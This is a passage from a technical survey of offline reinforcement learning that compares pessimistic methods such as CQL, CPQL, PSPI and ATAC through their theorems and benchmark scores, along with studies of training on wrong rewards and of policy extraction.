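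Like the SPIBB theorem, this one compares the learned policy only with the behavior policy. PEVI's theorem also allows comparison with better policies, as long as the data cover them. Che points out that CQL lowers its estimates directly, whereas the algorithms with full theoretical analyses work with a set of value functions that fit the data well. All six theorems are for the tabular setting, though Kumar and colleagues also study linear functions and very wide networks.

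### Measured values and early scores

To test the lower bound with ordinary neural networks, Kumar and colleagues compared each method's average predicted value for its policy with the discounted return the policy actually earned. These are the differences, predicted minus actual, on three datasets from the hopping robot. "Mixed" data come from the whole training run of a medium-quality policy.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
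|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

With only two networks in the ensemble, the overestimates ranged from millions to trillions. The table's averages agree with Theorem 3.2, but the theorem covers every recorded state, and an average could hide overestimates in some of them. Removing the raising term also reduced the robot's return by about 45% on the medium and mixed datasets, though it made almost no difference on medium-expert data.

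"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also compares the estimated values of random and recorded actions. Under CQL, the highest value among several random actions was generally below the value of the recorded action. Under BEAR it was above, and on expert data the difference grew during training until the policy deteriorated.

On D4RL in 2020, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy and did far better on most mixtures:

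| Dataset | Behavior cloning | Better of BEAR and BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29 | 48 | 58 |
| Walker2d, medium | 7 | 81 | 79 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10 | 11 | 111 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 1 | 3 | 91 |
| AntMaze, medium maze, "play" | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| AntMaze, large maze, "play" | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Hand twirling a pen, human data | 34 | 8 | 38 |
| Hand twirling a pen, human and cloned data | 57 | 27 | 39 |

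Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier methods depend on a model of the behavior policy, which is hard to fit when several policies collected the data. They tested CQL on five Atari games, using 1% of the data an online agent had collected. CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the best earlier method. Its lead on Seaquest and Asterix was much smaller.

The results depended on $\alpha$. The D4RL experiments set a target $\tau$ for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average recorded value, and raised $\alpha$ whenever the difference exceeded $\tau$. In the medium maze with "diverse" data, adjusting $\alpha$ this way succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed $\alpha=5$. But with $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With $\tau=10$, the Q-values diverged upward on several datasets with human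 demonstrations. Both failures show up in the predicted Q-values, so $\tau$ could be chosen without running policies in the real environment.

### Too much pessimism, and longer returns as a remedy

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) argues that CQL often underestimates values so much that the policy becomes overly cautious, because the penalty affects values inside the dataset as well as outside it. The tabular example shows how this can happen. Even the common action's value ends up 17.6 too low, although each update raises it.

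Several successors make the penalty more selective. MCQ (2022) uses a milder Bellman operator, CSVE (2023) learns conservative values for states instead of actions, and EPQ (2024) penalizes only states where the data cover too few actions. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that these methods need extra parts, such as a model of the behavior policy or another value network. Their method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty and changes only the regression labels.

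Like Ghanem and Ghogho's method, CPQL adds up $n$ recorded rewards before bootstrapping. It bootstraps from an action of the learned policy and averages the labels for different $n$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. At $\lambda=0.7$, the one-, two- and three-step labels get 30%, 21% and 15% of the weight. In practice the sum stops after five steps. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives CQL's ordinary labels.

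Because the behavior policy chose the recorded steps, the labels train the Q-function toward the value of a mixture policy, which follows the behavior policy with probability $\lambda$ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. That value depends less on the learned policy's choices, so a smaller penalty may be enough. The updates also converge faster, with each round shrinking errors by a factor of $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.7$ this factor is 0.967, which halves the error in about 21 rounds, compared with 69 at $\lambda=0$.

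Kim and Oh prove that for a large enough $\alpha$ the estimate is a lower bound on the mixture's value. However, the $\alpha$ that their theorem requires is *larger* than for CQL, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)(1-\gamma\lambda)},$$

about 11 at these settings. One reason is that the mixture incurs only a share $1-\lambda$ of the penalty. A second theorem compares the mixture with the behavior policy. At $\lambda=0$, it is CQL's Theorem 3.6.

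Their third theorem bounds the gap between the mixture and the optimal policy. Apart from sampling error and a term proportional to $\alpha(1-\lambda)$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\lambda R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*,\hat\pi_b)(s)\big].$$

If the behavior policy is at an average distance of 0.1 from the optimal one, this term is 1,400 at $\lambda=0.7$ and $R_{\max}=1$, while no return can exceed 100. More data won't reduce it, so the bound is informative only for near-optimal data. All three theorems describe the mixture, but the algorithm trains and deploys the learned policy alone.

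The clearest evidence for CPQL comes from a dataset that Kim and Oh made themselves, with 200,000 transitions from a walking robot whose policy scored 20. They used $\alpha=5$ throughout:

| | Score | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 20 | 193 |
| CQL | 46 | 76 |
| CPQL, $\lambda=0.3$ | 64 | 130 |
| CPQL, $\lambda=0.7$ | 81 | 174 |
| Optimal policy | 100 | 268 |

CQL's policy scored more than twice as high as the behavior policy, but the average Q-value for CQL's policy was less than half of the behavior policy's. Longer returns reduced this underestimation and improved the policy. Without the penalty, longer returns failed completely. At $\lambda=0.7$, the average Q-value was 439 and the score was close to zero.

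On D4RL, the total scores were as follows. Most of those for the other methods come from earlier papers.

| Task group | CQL | IQL | CSVE | EPQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 15 datasets | 1,010 | 1,033 | 1,121 | 1,194 | 1,252 |
| Robotic hand, 8 datasets | 94 | 118 | 169 | 129 | 167 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 304 | 378 | – | 326 | 398 |

CPQL takes only about 4% longer to train than CQL, but its scores reflect more tuning. Kim and Oh chose $\alpha$ from seven values and $\lambda$ from eight, separately for each dataset. On four datasets they chose $\lambda=0$, which removes the longer returns. These include the medium dataset for the HalfCheetah robot, where CPQL scored 67 and CQL 47, so that difference must come from the penalty weight or other settings. They used $\alpha=0.1$ on that dataset, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the common range for CQL.

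## Pessimism over all value functions consistent with the data: PSPI and ATAC

CQL's six theorems cover only the tabular setting, and PEVI's bonus needs a linear MDP. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proposes a form of pessimism that works with any function class that satisfies Bellman completeness. The learner keeps every value function consistent with the data and evaluates each policy using the least favorable one. Uehara and Sun do the same with models of the environment, but Xie and Cheng's method needs no model.

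### Keeping every function with a small Bellman error

Let $\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi)$ be an estimate of the mean squared Bellman error of $f$ on the data, and $J_f(\pi)$ the return that $f$ predicts from the start. The learner solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}J_f(\pi),\qquad \mathcal F_\pi=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The set $\mathcal F_\pi$ is called the version space of $\pi$. The minimum applies only to the value at the start, which makes it less pessimistic than subtracting a bonus at every state-action pair. Suppose a policy moves from the start to state B or state C with equal probability, and the version space contains two functions. One underestimates the policy's value by 1 at B and is correct at C, and the other does the reverse. Separate lower bounds for each state would be 1 too low at both B and C, which makes the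 value at the start 1 too low. Each function underestimates only one of the two states, so the minimum over the version space is only 0.5 too low at the start.

As explained in the first section, the squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and its label also includes the variance of the next state's value, so a wrong function can have a lower loss than the true one. For example, suppose an action leads to state X or Y with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from X or 0 from Y. Ignoring discounting, the true values are 0.5 for the action, 1 at X and 0 at Y. A wrong candidate assigns 0.5 to all three. If 80% of the recorded transitions contain the action and 10% start from each of X and Y, the true function has a loss of 0.2 and the wrong one has a loss of 0.05.

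With two independent next states for each recorded pair, the learner could remove this bias, which is why Jiang and Xie call it the double-sampling problem. But only a simulator can supply the second draw. The correction therefore subtracts the loss of a second function $g$ from a helper class $\mathcal G$:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi)=\mathcal L(f;f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\mathcal L(g;f),\qquad \mathcal L(g;f)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(g(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2 .$$

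The best $g$ can't predict which next state will occur, so its loss measures the variance. In the example, the corrected loss is 0 for the true function and 0.05 for the wrong one.

Xie and colleagues use $\mathcal F$ itself as the helper class, so the correction is accurate if $\mathcal F$ is Bellman complete. If $\mathcal F$ lacks the Bellman update of some $f$, the subtracted loss is too large and a bad function may not be ruled out. But the true function $Q^\pi$ is never ruled out if it is in $\mathcal F$, because it is the best predictor of its own labels. A failure of completeness can therefore loosen the lower bound but not invalidate it. This is why Jiang and Xie's version of the theorem needs completeness only for the comparison policy.

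### The single-policy guarantee

Xie and colleagues set the threshold to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

if the class contains every $Q^\pi$ exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $Q^\pi$ then survives for every policy at once, and the lowest surviving value $J^-(\pi)$ is at most $J(\pi)$. As with the two bandit arms,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J^-(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J^-(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}),$$

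because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. Now let $f$ be the surviving function that gives $J^-(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})$. By the telescoping identity and the change of distribution from the first section,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J_f(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}f)^2\big]}\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

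where $\mu$ is the data distribution. The last step holds because $f$ passed the threshold.

The version space can be large in practice. With ten billion functions, ten billion policies, $\delta=0.05$ and a million transitions, it can include a function whose root-mean-square Bellman error is about 8% of $V_{\max}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of that size in the same direction at every step adds up to about eight times $V_{\max}$.

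The theorem also allows for gaps in coverage. If the comparison policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that the data never contain, its coverage coefficient is infinite. But the proof can treat that 1% separately and bound the resulting loss by how much the surviving functions disagree. If they differ by at most 5% of $V_{\max}$, the extra loss at $\gamma=0.99$ is at most 10% of $V_{\max}$. The proof chooses the best split, whereas the user has to choose SPIBB's count threshold and BEAR's density threshold.

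With linear functions of $d$ features, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac dn}\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}\Big[\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}\Big],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. PEVI's bound has $d/\sqrt n$ in place of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so with 100 features it needs about 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. Xie and colleagues claim this gain only for small, finite action sets. They also avoid the linear MDP assumption, since no bonus takes the labels outside the linear class. Their original proof used greedy policies and contained a mistake, and the corrected version uses softmax policies. Completeness must therefore hold under all softmax policies, which, as Golowich and Moitra point out, doesn't follow from ordinary linear Bellman completeness.

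### PSPI: one critic and one small policy change per round

Searching over all policies, each with its own version space, is infeasible. Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), from the same work, alternates two steps:

$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ J_f(\pi_k)+\lambda\,\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi_k),\qquad \pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)} .$$

The first step finds a pessimistic critic for the current policy, using a penalty instead of the threshold. The second step shifts probability toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. After $K$ rounds, PSPI returns a mixture that draws one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode.

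For each round, the loss against a comparison policy splits into three terms:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J(\pi_k)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}[f_k(s,\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-f_k(s,\pi_k)]}_{\text{policy's regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}}[\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f_k-f_k]}_{\text{error on covered pairs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_k}}[f_k-\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f_k]}_{\text{optimism}}\Big).$$

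The last term is proportional to $J_{f_k}(\pi_k)-J(\pi_k)$, so a pessimistic critic keeps it at or below zero, up to statistical error. Single-policy coverage controls the middle term.

A greedy policy would make the first term zero or negative, but PSPI has to choose the policy before it computes the critic. Suppose there are two actions, and in every round the critic gives 0 to the action the policy makes more likely and 1 to the other. A policy that always switches to the action with the higher average so far can get 0 in every round, while one of the fixed actions averages at least 0.5. The multiplicative update avoids this by changing the probabilities slowly. In each state, its average regret is at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/(2K)}$ with a suitable $\eta$, for any sequence of critics. At $\gamma=0.99$ with two actions, reducing the regret's contribution to the loss to 10% of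 $V_{\max}$ takes about 350,000 rounds.

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) extends the result to continuous actions by replacing $\log|\mathcal A|$ with the average KL divergence of the comparison policy from the initial one. The comparison policy then has to be random, because a policy that takes one exact action in each state has infinite KL divergence from any smooth distribution.

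PSPI needs much more data than the exact search because each policy depends on all earlier critics, so the set of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For general function classes, its error falls only as $n^{-1/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the exact search, so halving the error takes 32 times the data instead of 4 times. For linear functions, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$ because the sum of all earlier critics is still one linear function. Unlike the exact search, PSPI also needs completeness for every policy it might produce.

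With linear functions, the critic solves a convex quadratic program. In *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) developed a similar linear method for problems with a fixed number of steps. Their critic solves a convex program to find the lowest value consistent with the data, and their actor uses softmax policies. They assume that Bellman updates under the actor's policies stay linear, which is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. Their bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy's average features, and they prove a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

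### ATAC: pessimism relative to the behavior policy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the critic minimizes. In their method, ATAC, the critic looks for a value function that makes the policy look as bad as possible *compared with the behavior policy*:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi),\qquad f^\pi=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f),\qquad \mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big].$$

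Here $\mathcal E$ is the mean squared Bellman error. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the actor moves first and the critic responds. A smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism, because the critic is penalized less for inconsistency with the data.

The main result is that the solution is at least as good as the behavior policy for *every* $\beta\ge0$. It assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains every $Q^\pi$, that $\Pi$ contains the behavior policy $\pi_b$, and that $\mu$ is the distribution of that policy's own visits. A standard identity gives $\mathcal L(\pi,Q^\pi)=(1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b))$. Since $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error and the critic could have chosen it,

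$$\mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)\ \le\ \mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f^\pi)\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big).$$

The actor can always choose the behavior policy, for which $\mathcal L$ is zero whatever the critic does. The lower bound on improvement for the actor's best policy is therefore at least zero.

At $\beta=0$, the critic does not use rewards, and ATAC imitates the behavior policy. PSPI has no such safe setting, because without the Bellman-error term its critic picks the function with the lowest initial value, which gives the actor no information about the data. ATAC's safety result depends so little on rewards that *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses ATAC to study learning from wrong rewards.

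In a problem with one decision and no limits on $f$, the critic's minimum has a closed form, and the actor maximizes

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)-\frac{\chi^2(\pi)}{2\beta}.$$

This is CQL's chi-squared penalty with $\alpha=1/(2\beta)$. But in ATAC's theory, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, so the penalty disappears as the data grow. With this choice of $\beta$ and Bellman completeness, ATAC also competes with any policy the data cover, up to an error of order $n^{-1/3}$ plus the actor's regret.

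With finite data, and apart from the actor's regret, the possible loss against the behavior policy is on the order of

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,n}.$$

It vanishes for any $\beta$ that grows more slowly than $n$. For the classes and the million transitions in the earlier example, the first term at $\gamma=0.99$ is still 70% of $V_{\max}$, ignoring constants. "Improvement" here means that the loss tends to zero as $n$ grows, so a small dataset can produce a worse policy.

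### The deep version and its early results

These are total D4RL scores from 2022 on nine locomotion datasets of medium, mixed, and medium-expert quality. "Deep PSPI" is ATAC's code with PSPI's critic objective.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| ATAC | 792 |
| IQL | 693 |
| Deep PSPI | 651 |
| TD3+BC | 633 |
| CQL | 605 |

Cheng and colleagues took the other three methods' scores from their original papers. In the IQL experiments, CQL scored 699 and TD3+BC scored 677, which leaves ATAC a smaller lead. Cheng and colleagues also chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset using returns from the real environment.

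Experiments on the hopping robot tested the claim about $\beta$. ATAC beat the behavior policy at nearly all values of $\beta$ except very large ones (in one case, from 0.01 to 10), while deep PSPI did so only in a narrow range. These results use the best of nine checkpoints from each run, so they don't establish that the final policy beats the behavior policy as reliably.

ATAC failed to match the behavior policy at any setting when trained on human demonstrations with a robotic hand. In the door-opening task, it scored 2.5 against the demonstrators' 28.6. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depend on more than the current state. If so, the policy class doesn't contain the behavior policy and the theorem doesn't apply. None of the other offline methods they compared improved on the demonstrations either.

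ATAC's code differs from the analyzed algorithm in several ways:

- The critic takes gradient steps on a temporal-difference loss, meaning the squared gap to the reward plus the predicted next value. Half of the loss uses the critic's own next value and half uses the lower value from two delayed copies.
- The code doesn't subtract a helper function's loss. This matters less on simulated robots, whose transitions are deterministic, than it would in a noisy environment.
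- One policy network replaces the sum of all earlier critics, and the code returns the last policy instead of a mixture. The optimizer, Adam, has no regret guarantee for neural networks.

The first change helped in practice. The critic's error diverged on mixed data from the hopping robot when it used only the delayed copies. Training was stable when the critic used only its own estimate of the next value, but the resulting policy was poor.

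Jiang and Xie argue that temporal-difference updates break the guarantee. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, these updates start at the last step and fix its values before fitting the previous step. Suppose the estimate for an unrecorded action at step 2 could be anything from 7 to 13, and the first regression returns 13. Minimizing the value at step 1 over the whole version space would select 7, but a critic that works backward has already fixed 13 and can only fit labels computed from it. ATAC's critic does push values down at every recorded state, which may help explain its results, but the theorem applies to the exact minimizer.

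### Assuming density ratios instead of completeness

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, avoid completeness by learning a second kind of function, the ratio $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ between a policy's visits and the data. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, solves

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[v(s_0)]+\mathbb E_\mu\Big[w(s,a)\big(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\big)-\alpha h\big(w(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

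where $h$ is a strongly convex function such as $w^2/2$. The function $v$ acts as a price on weights that no policy's visits could produce. Because $v(s')$ isn't squared, a single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate, and the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. The learned policy is the behavior policy with its action probabilities multiplied by $w$.

The guarantee needs only that $\mathcal W$ and $\mathcal V$ contain the solution of the penalized problem and that the data cover the corresponding policy. This is consistent with the planted-subset counterexample, because no class of moderate size contains the right ratio there.

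The penalty $\alpha h$ is essential. Suppose going left leads to a state with value 1, and going right leads to a state that the data don't cover, where one of two actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. Both routes have value 1 under optimal play. Without the penalty, the objective is the same for weights that go left and weights that go right, even with infinite data, and a learner that goes right has to guess between the two actions.

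Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ relative to the best penalized policy takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ transitions, and relative to the optimal policy it takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$, because $\alpha$ must also shrink. With a density ratio of at most 2, $\gamma=0.9$ and a target loss of 10% of the highest return, the formula gives 64 trillion transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The classes must also contain a different solution for each $\alpha$, until $\alpha$ is small enough that the best ratio stops changing.

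### Error bounds for ordinary neural networks

The bounds for PSPI and ATAC use the size of $\mathcal F$ without saying how large a network has to be to contain a good approximation. Wu, Jiao and colleagues, in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), analyze an ATAC-style problem with a threshold $\varepsilon$ on the Bellman error, using networks for both the values and the policy. They allow consecutive transitions to depend on each other, as in real logs, if the dependence fades quickly. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and target functions of smoothness $\zeta$, the error is on the order of

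$$n^{-\zeta^*/(d+2\zeta^*)}+\sqrt\varepsilon,\qquad \zeta^*=\zeta\min(1,\zeta),$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on $d$ and on coverage. The hopping robot has 14 coordinates for its state and action together. If the functions are only Lipschitz ($\zeta=1$), the first term falls as $n^{-1/16}$, and halving it takes about 65,000 times as much data. At $\zeta=2$ it takes 512 times as much. If the data lie near a set of much lower dimension, a smaller number replaces $d$ in the exponent. With 4 in its place and $\zeta=1$, halving the term takes 64 times the data.

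The bound's constants depend on how well the data cover the *learned* policy, a requirement that pessimism was supposed to remove. The bound applies to the pessimistic objective, not the return, and only to the exact solution of the max-min problem. Wu and colleagues leave the training algorithm to future work.

### A policy network with its own parameters

PSPI changes the action probabilities in each state separately, but in a policy network all states share the same parameters. Jiang and Xie (2025) called handling such policies efficiently an open problem.

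Suppose two states appear equally often in the data, but the comparison policy spends 90% of its time in the first. Raising a shared parameter improves the learned policy by 1 in the first state and worsens it by 1 in the second. The average change is zero over the data but a gain of 0.8 over the comparison policy's states. If the comparison policy instead spends 90% of its time in the second state, the parameter should be lowered, even though the data are the same. Good coverage doesn't help, because gains and losses cancel in the average over the data, unlike squared errors, which are never negative.

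Li and colleagues call this contextual coupling. They prove that any "local" update, one that uses only statistics under the data distribution, can have constant regret per round on some problem, even with infinite data and exact critics. ATAC's actor makes local updates. The obstacle concerns the claim that ATAC can compete with better policies that the data cover, rather than its comparison with the behavior policy, for which the relevant states are those in the data.

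They then add an assumption that makes local updates work. Let $A_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)-f_k(s,\pi_k)$ be the critic's advantage for an action. The first of their two updates changes the parameters in the direction $v_k$ that solves a regression:

$$v_k=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(A_k(s,a)-v^\top\nabla\log\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared error is never negative, so single-policy coverage bounds it on the comparison policy's states. As the data and the number of rounds grow, the regret falls to about $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest regression error any $v$ can achieve. This error is zero if the policy is a softmax of linear functions and the critic uses the same features. With $C=4$, a root-mean-square mismatch of 1% of $V_{\max}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the lost return is twice $V_{\max}$.

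The second update minimizes the largest average mismatch that can be produced by reweighting the data by a factor of at most $C$. Its remaining error never exceeds the bound for the first update, but the user has to know $C$ reasonably well. If the data come from the comparison policy, this update becomes a step of behavior cloning. In a small test of that case, it approached the comparison policy's return, while the regression update leveled off at a lower return.

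Li and colleagues have solved only part of the problem. Both updates assume a routine that returns a pessimistic critic for any policy, and computing that critic remains hard with neural networks. The analysis also needs smooth log-probabilities, which deterministic policies such as those of TD3+BC and ReBRAC lack. Li and colleagues leave both deterministic and diffusion policies as open problems.

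## Experiments with deep networks: what accounts for good and bad results

In theory, ATAC can match the behavior policy without using rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Misra and colleagues, reports that ATAC and several other methods often outperform the behavior policy even when the rewards in the dataset are wrong. This makes many benchmark scores harder to interpret.

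### Good policies from wrong rewards

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. It then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired return. It used the true reward only to score the finished policies.

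On data from the hopping robot, ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often beat both the behavior policy and plain imitation. In a few cases they also beat the agent trained on the true reward. They kept the robot upright longer, though none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li, Misra and colleagues explain this by two things working together. One is pessimism. Suppose the negated reward is −0.5 per step and no reward can be lower than −1. At $\gamma=0.99$, hopping on is worth −50, but a pessimistic learner may value leaving the data at −100, so it keeps hopping. (For the wrong-reward runs on the hopping and walking robots, they removed the transitions that end an episode. Otherwise a fall would have had a known value of zero, and the agent would have preferred it.)

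This follows from the single-policy guarantees. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for pairs outside the support of the data and 0 for pairs inside it. The data can't distinguish the wrong reward $\tilde r$ from $\tilde r-\lambda c$, because the two agree on every recorded pair. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough to allow for both, its guarantee holds for both. A comparison policy that stays inside the support never pays the penalty, so

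$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

With more data and more pessimism, the learned policy spends less time outside the support of the data, whatever the rewards are. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI, VI-LCB, MOPO and MOReL, among others.

The way people collect data also explains part of the results. An episode with the hopping robot ends when the robot falls, so the longest episodes are also the best. In the medium-quality dataset, the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. A policy that stays within such data for a long time has to hop well. Expert data have a similar effect, because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

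The effect mostly disappears when the data lack this bias. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards usually did about as well as imitation at best. Mixed data from the hopping and walking robots contain many ways to stay upright, and agents trained on these data with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. The algorithm also matters, since CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot, while IQL was more robust despite having no explicit pessimism.

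Data for goal-reaching tasks can have a similar bias. On 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, each dataset had 10 scripted demonstrations and 100 noisy ones, and failed attempts ended after 500 steps. Trained with wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally did at least as well as imitation.

A high score on the hopping or walking robot is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned which actions are valuable. Both robots count toward nearly all the locomotion totals in earlier sections. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, and measure a dataset's bias as

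$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If these are 100 and 80, the bias is 5, and a method that scores 85 has shown little about its value learning. The D4RL part of the study covered only locomotion. High scores in the larger AntMaze mazes are better evidence, because imitation and one-step learning score close to zero there.

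### A good value function and a poor policy

A method that learns values well can still lose much of the benefit when it turns them into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested these two steps separately. They used IQL, the one-step method SARSA, and a contrastive method for reaching goals, all of which learn values without a policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each step independently. In 15,488 training runs on eight environments, they compared three ways to extract a policy: IQL's own weighted imitation, a policy gradient with a cloning term (as in TD3+BC), and picking the highest-valued of several actions sampled from an imitation model.

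| Task | Value learning | Weighted imitation | Gradient with cloning | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Ant, large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant, large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the walking robot, changing the extraction method nearly doubles the score, while changing the value-learning method makes little difference. In the maze, value learning matters more, as in the original IQL experiments. In 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method, the gradient method did at least as well as weighted imitation.

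Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted imitation can do worse than following the gradient of the learned value function. Weighted imitation can only produce actions between recorded ones, while the gradient can move the policy a little beyond them. Exponential weights also waste data, since one transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 with weight $e^2$. And because every weight is positive, a flexible network can memorize all recorded actions, good and bad, which amounts to plain imitation.

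Coverage-based theory doesn't address this failure. The limit theorem for IQL covers only the value function, and the analysis of PSPI assumes that the policy can change separately in each state.

The same study also looked at how policies behave in unfamiliar states. After offline training on six D4RL tasks, Park and colleagues let IQL agents continue learning online and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, this distance hardly changed on the training states or on held-out states from the same dataset. It shrank only on the states the agents visited, and the agents' scores followed the distance on those states most closely. The offline policies were apparently already about as good as they could be on the states in the data.

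This agrees with coverage-based theory, in which a small average error over the data does not imply a small error in states missing from the data. The theory's remedy is to lower the estimated value of policies that visit those states. However, IQL and TD3+BC constrain actions, not states, and no coverage coefficient describes how a network behaves in states absent from its training data.

Broader data helped. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data, IQL generally did better, even though the recorded actions were worse. The wrong-reward study found that diverse data can hurt, but there the learner had no correct rewards to separate good behavior from bad. Another remedy leaves training unchanged and shifts each action as the agent acts:

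$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

This improved IQL on many of the eight tasks tested. It is the opposite of pessimism, because it relies more on the Q-function in states where the data may not constrain it.

### A billion transitions and long horizons

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether missing data was the main problem by collecting up to a billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving two large button puzzles with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. To rule out other causes, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that might lie outside the data. They also checked that the same kind of data was sufficient for versions with fewer objects.

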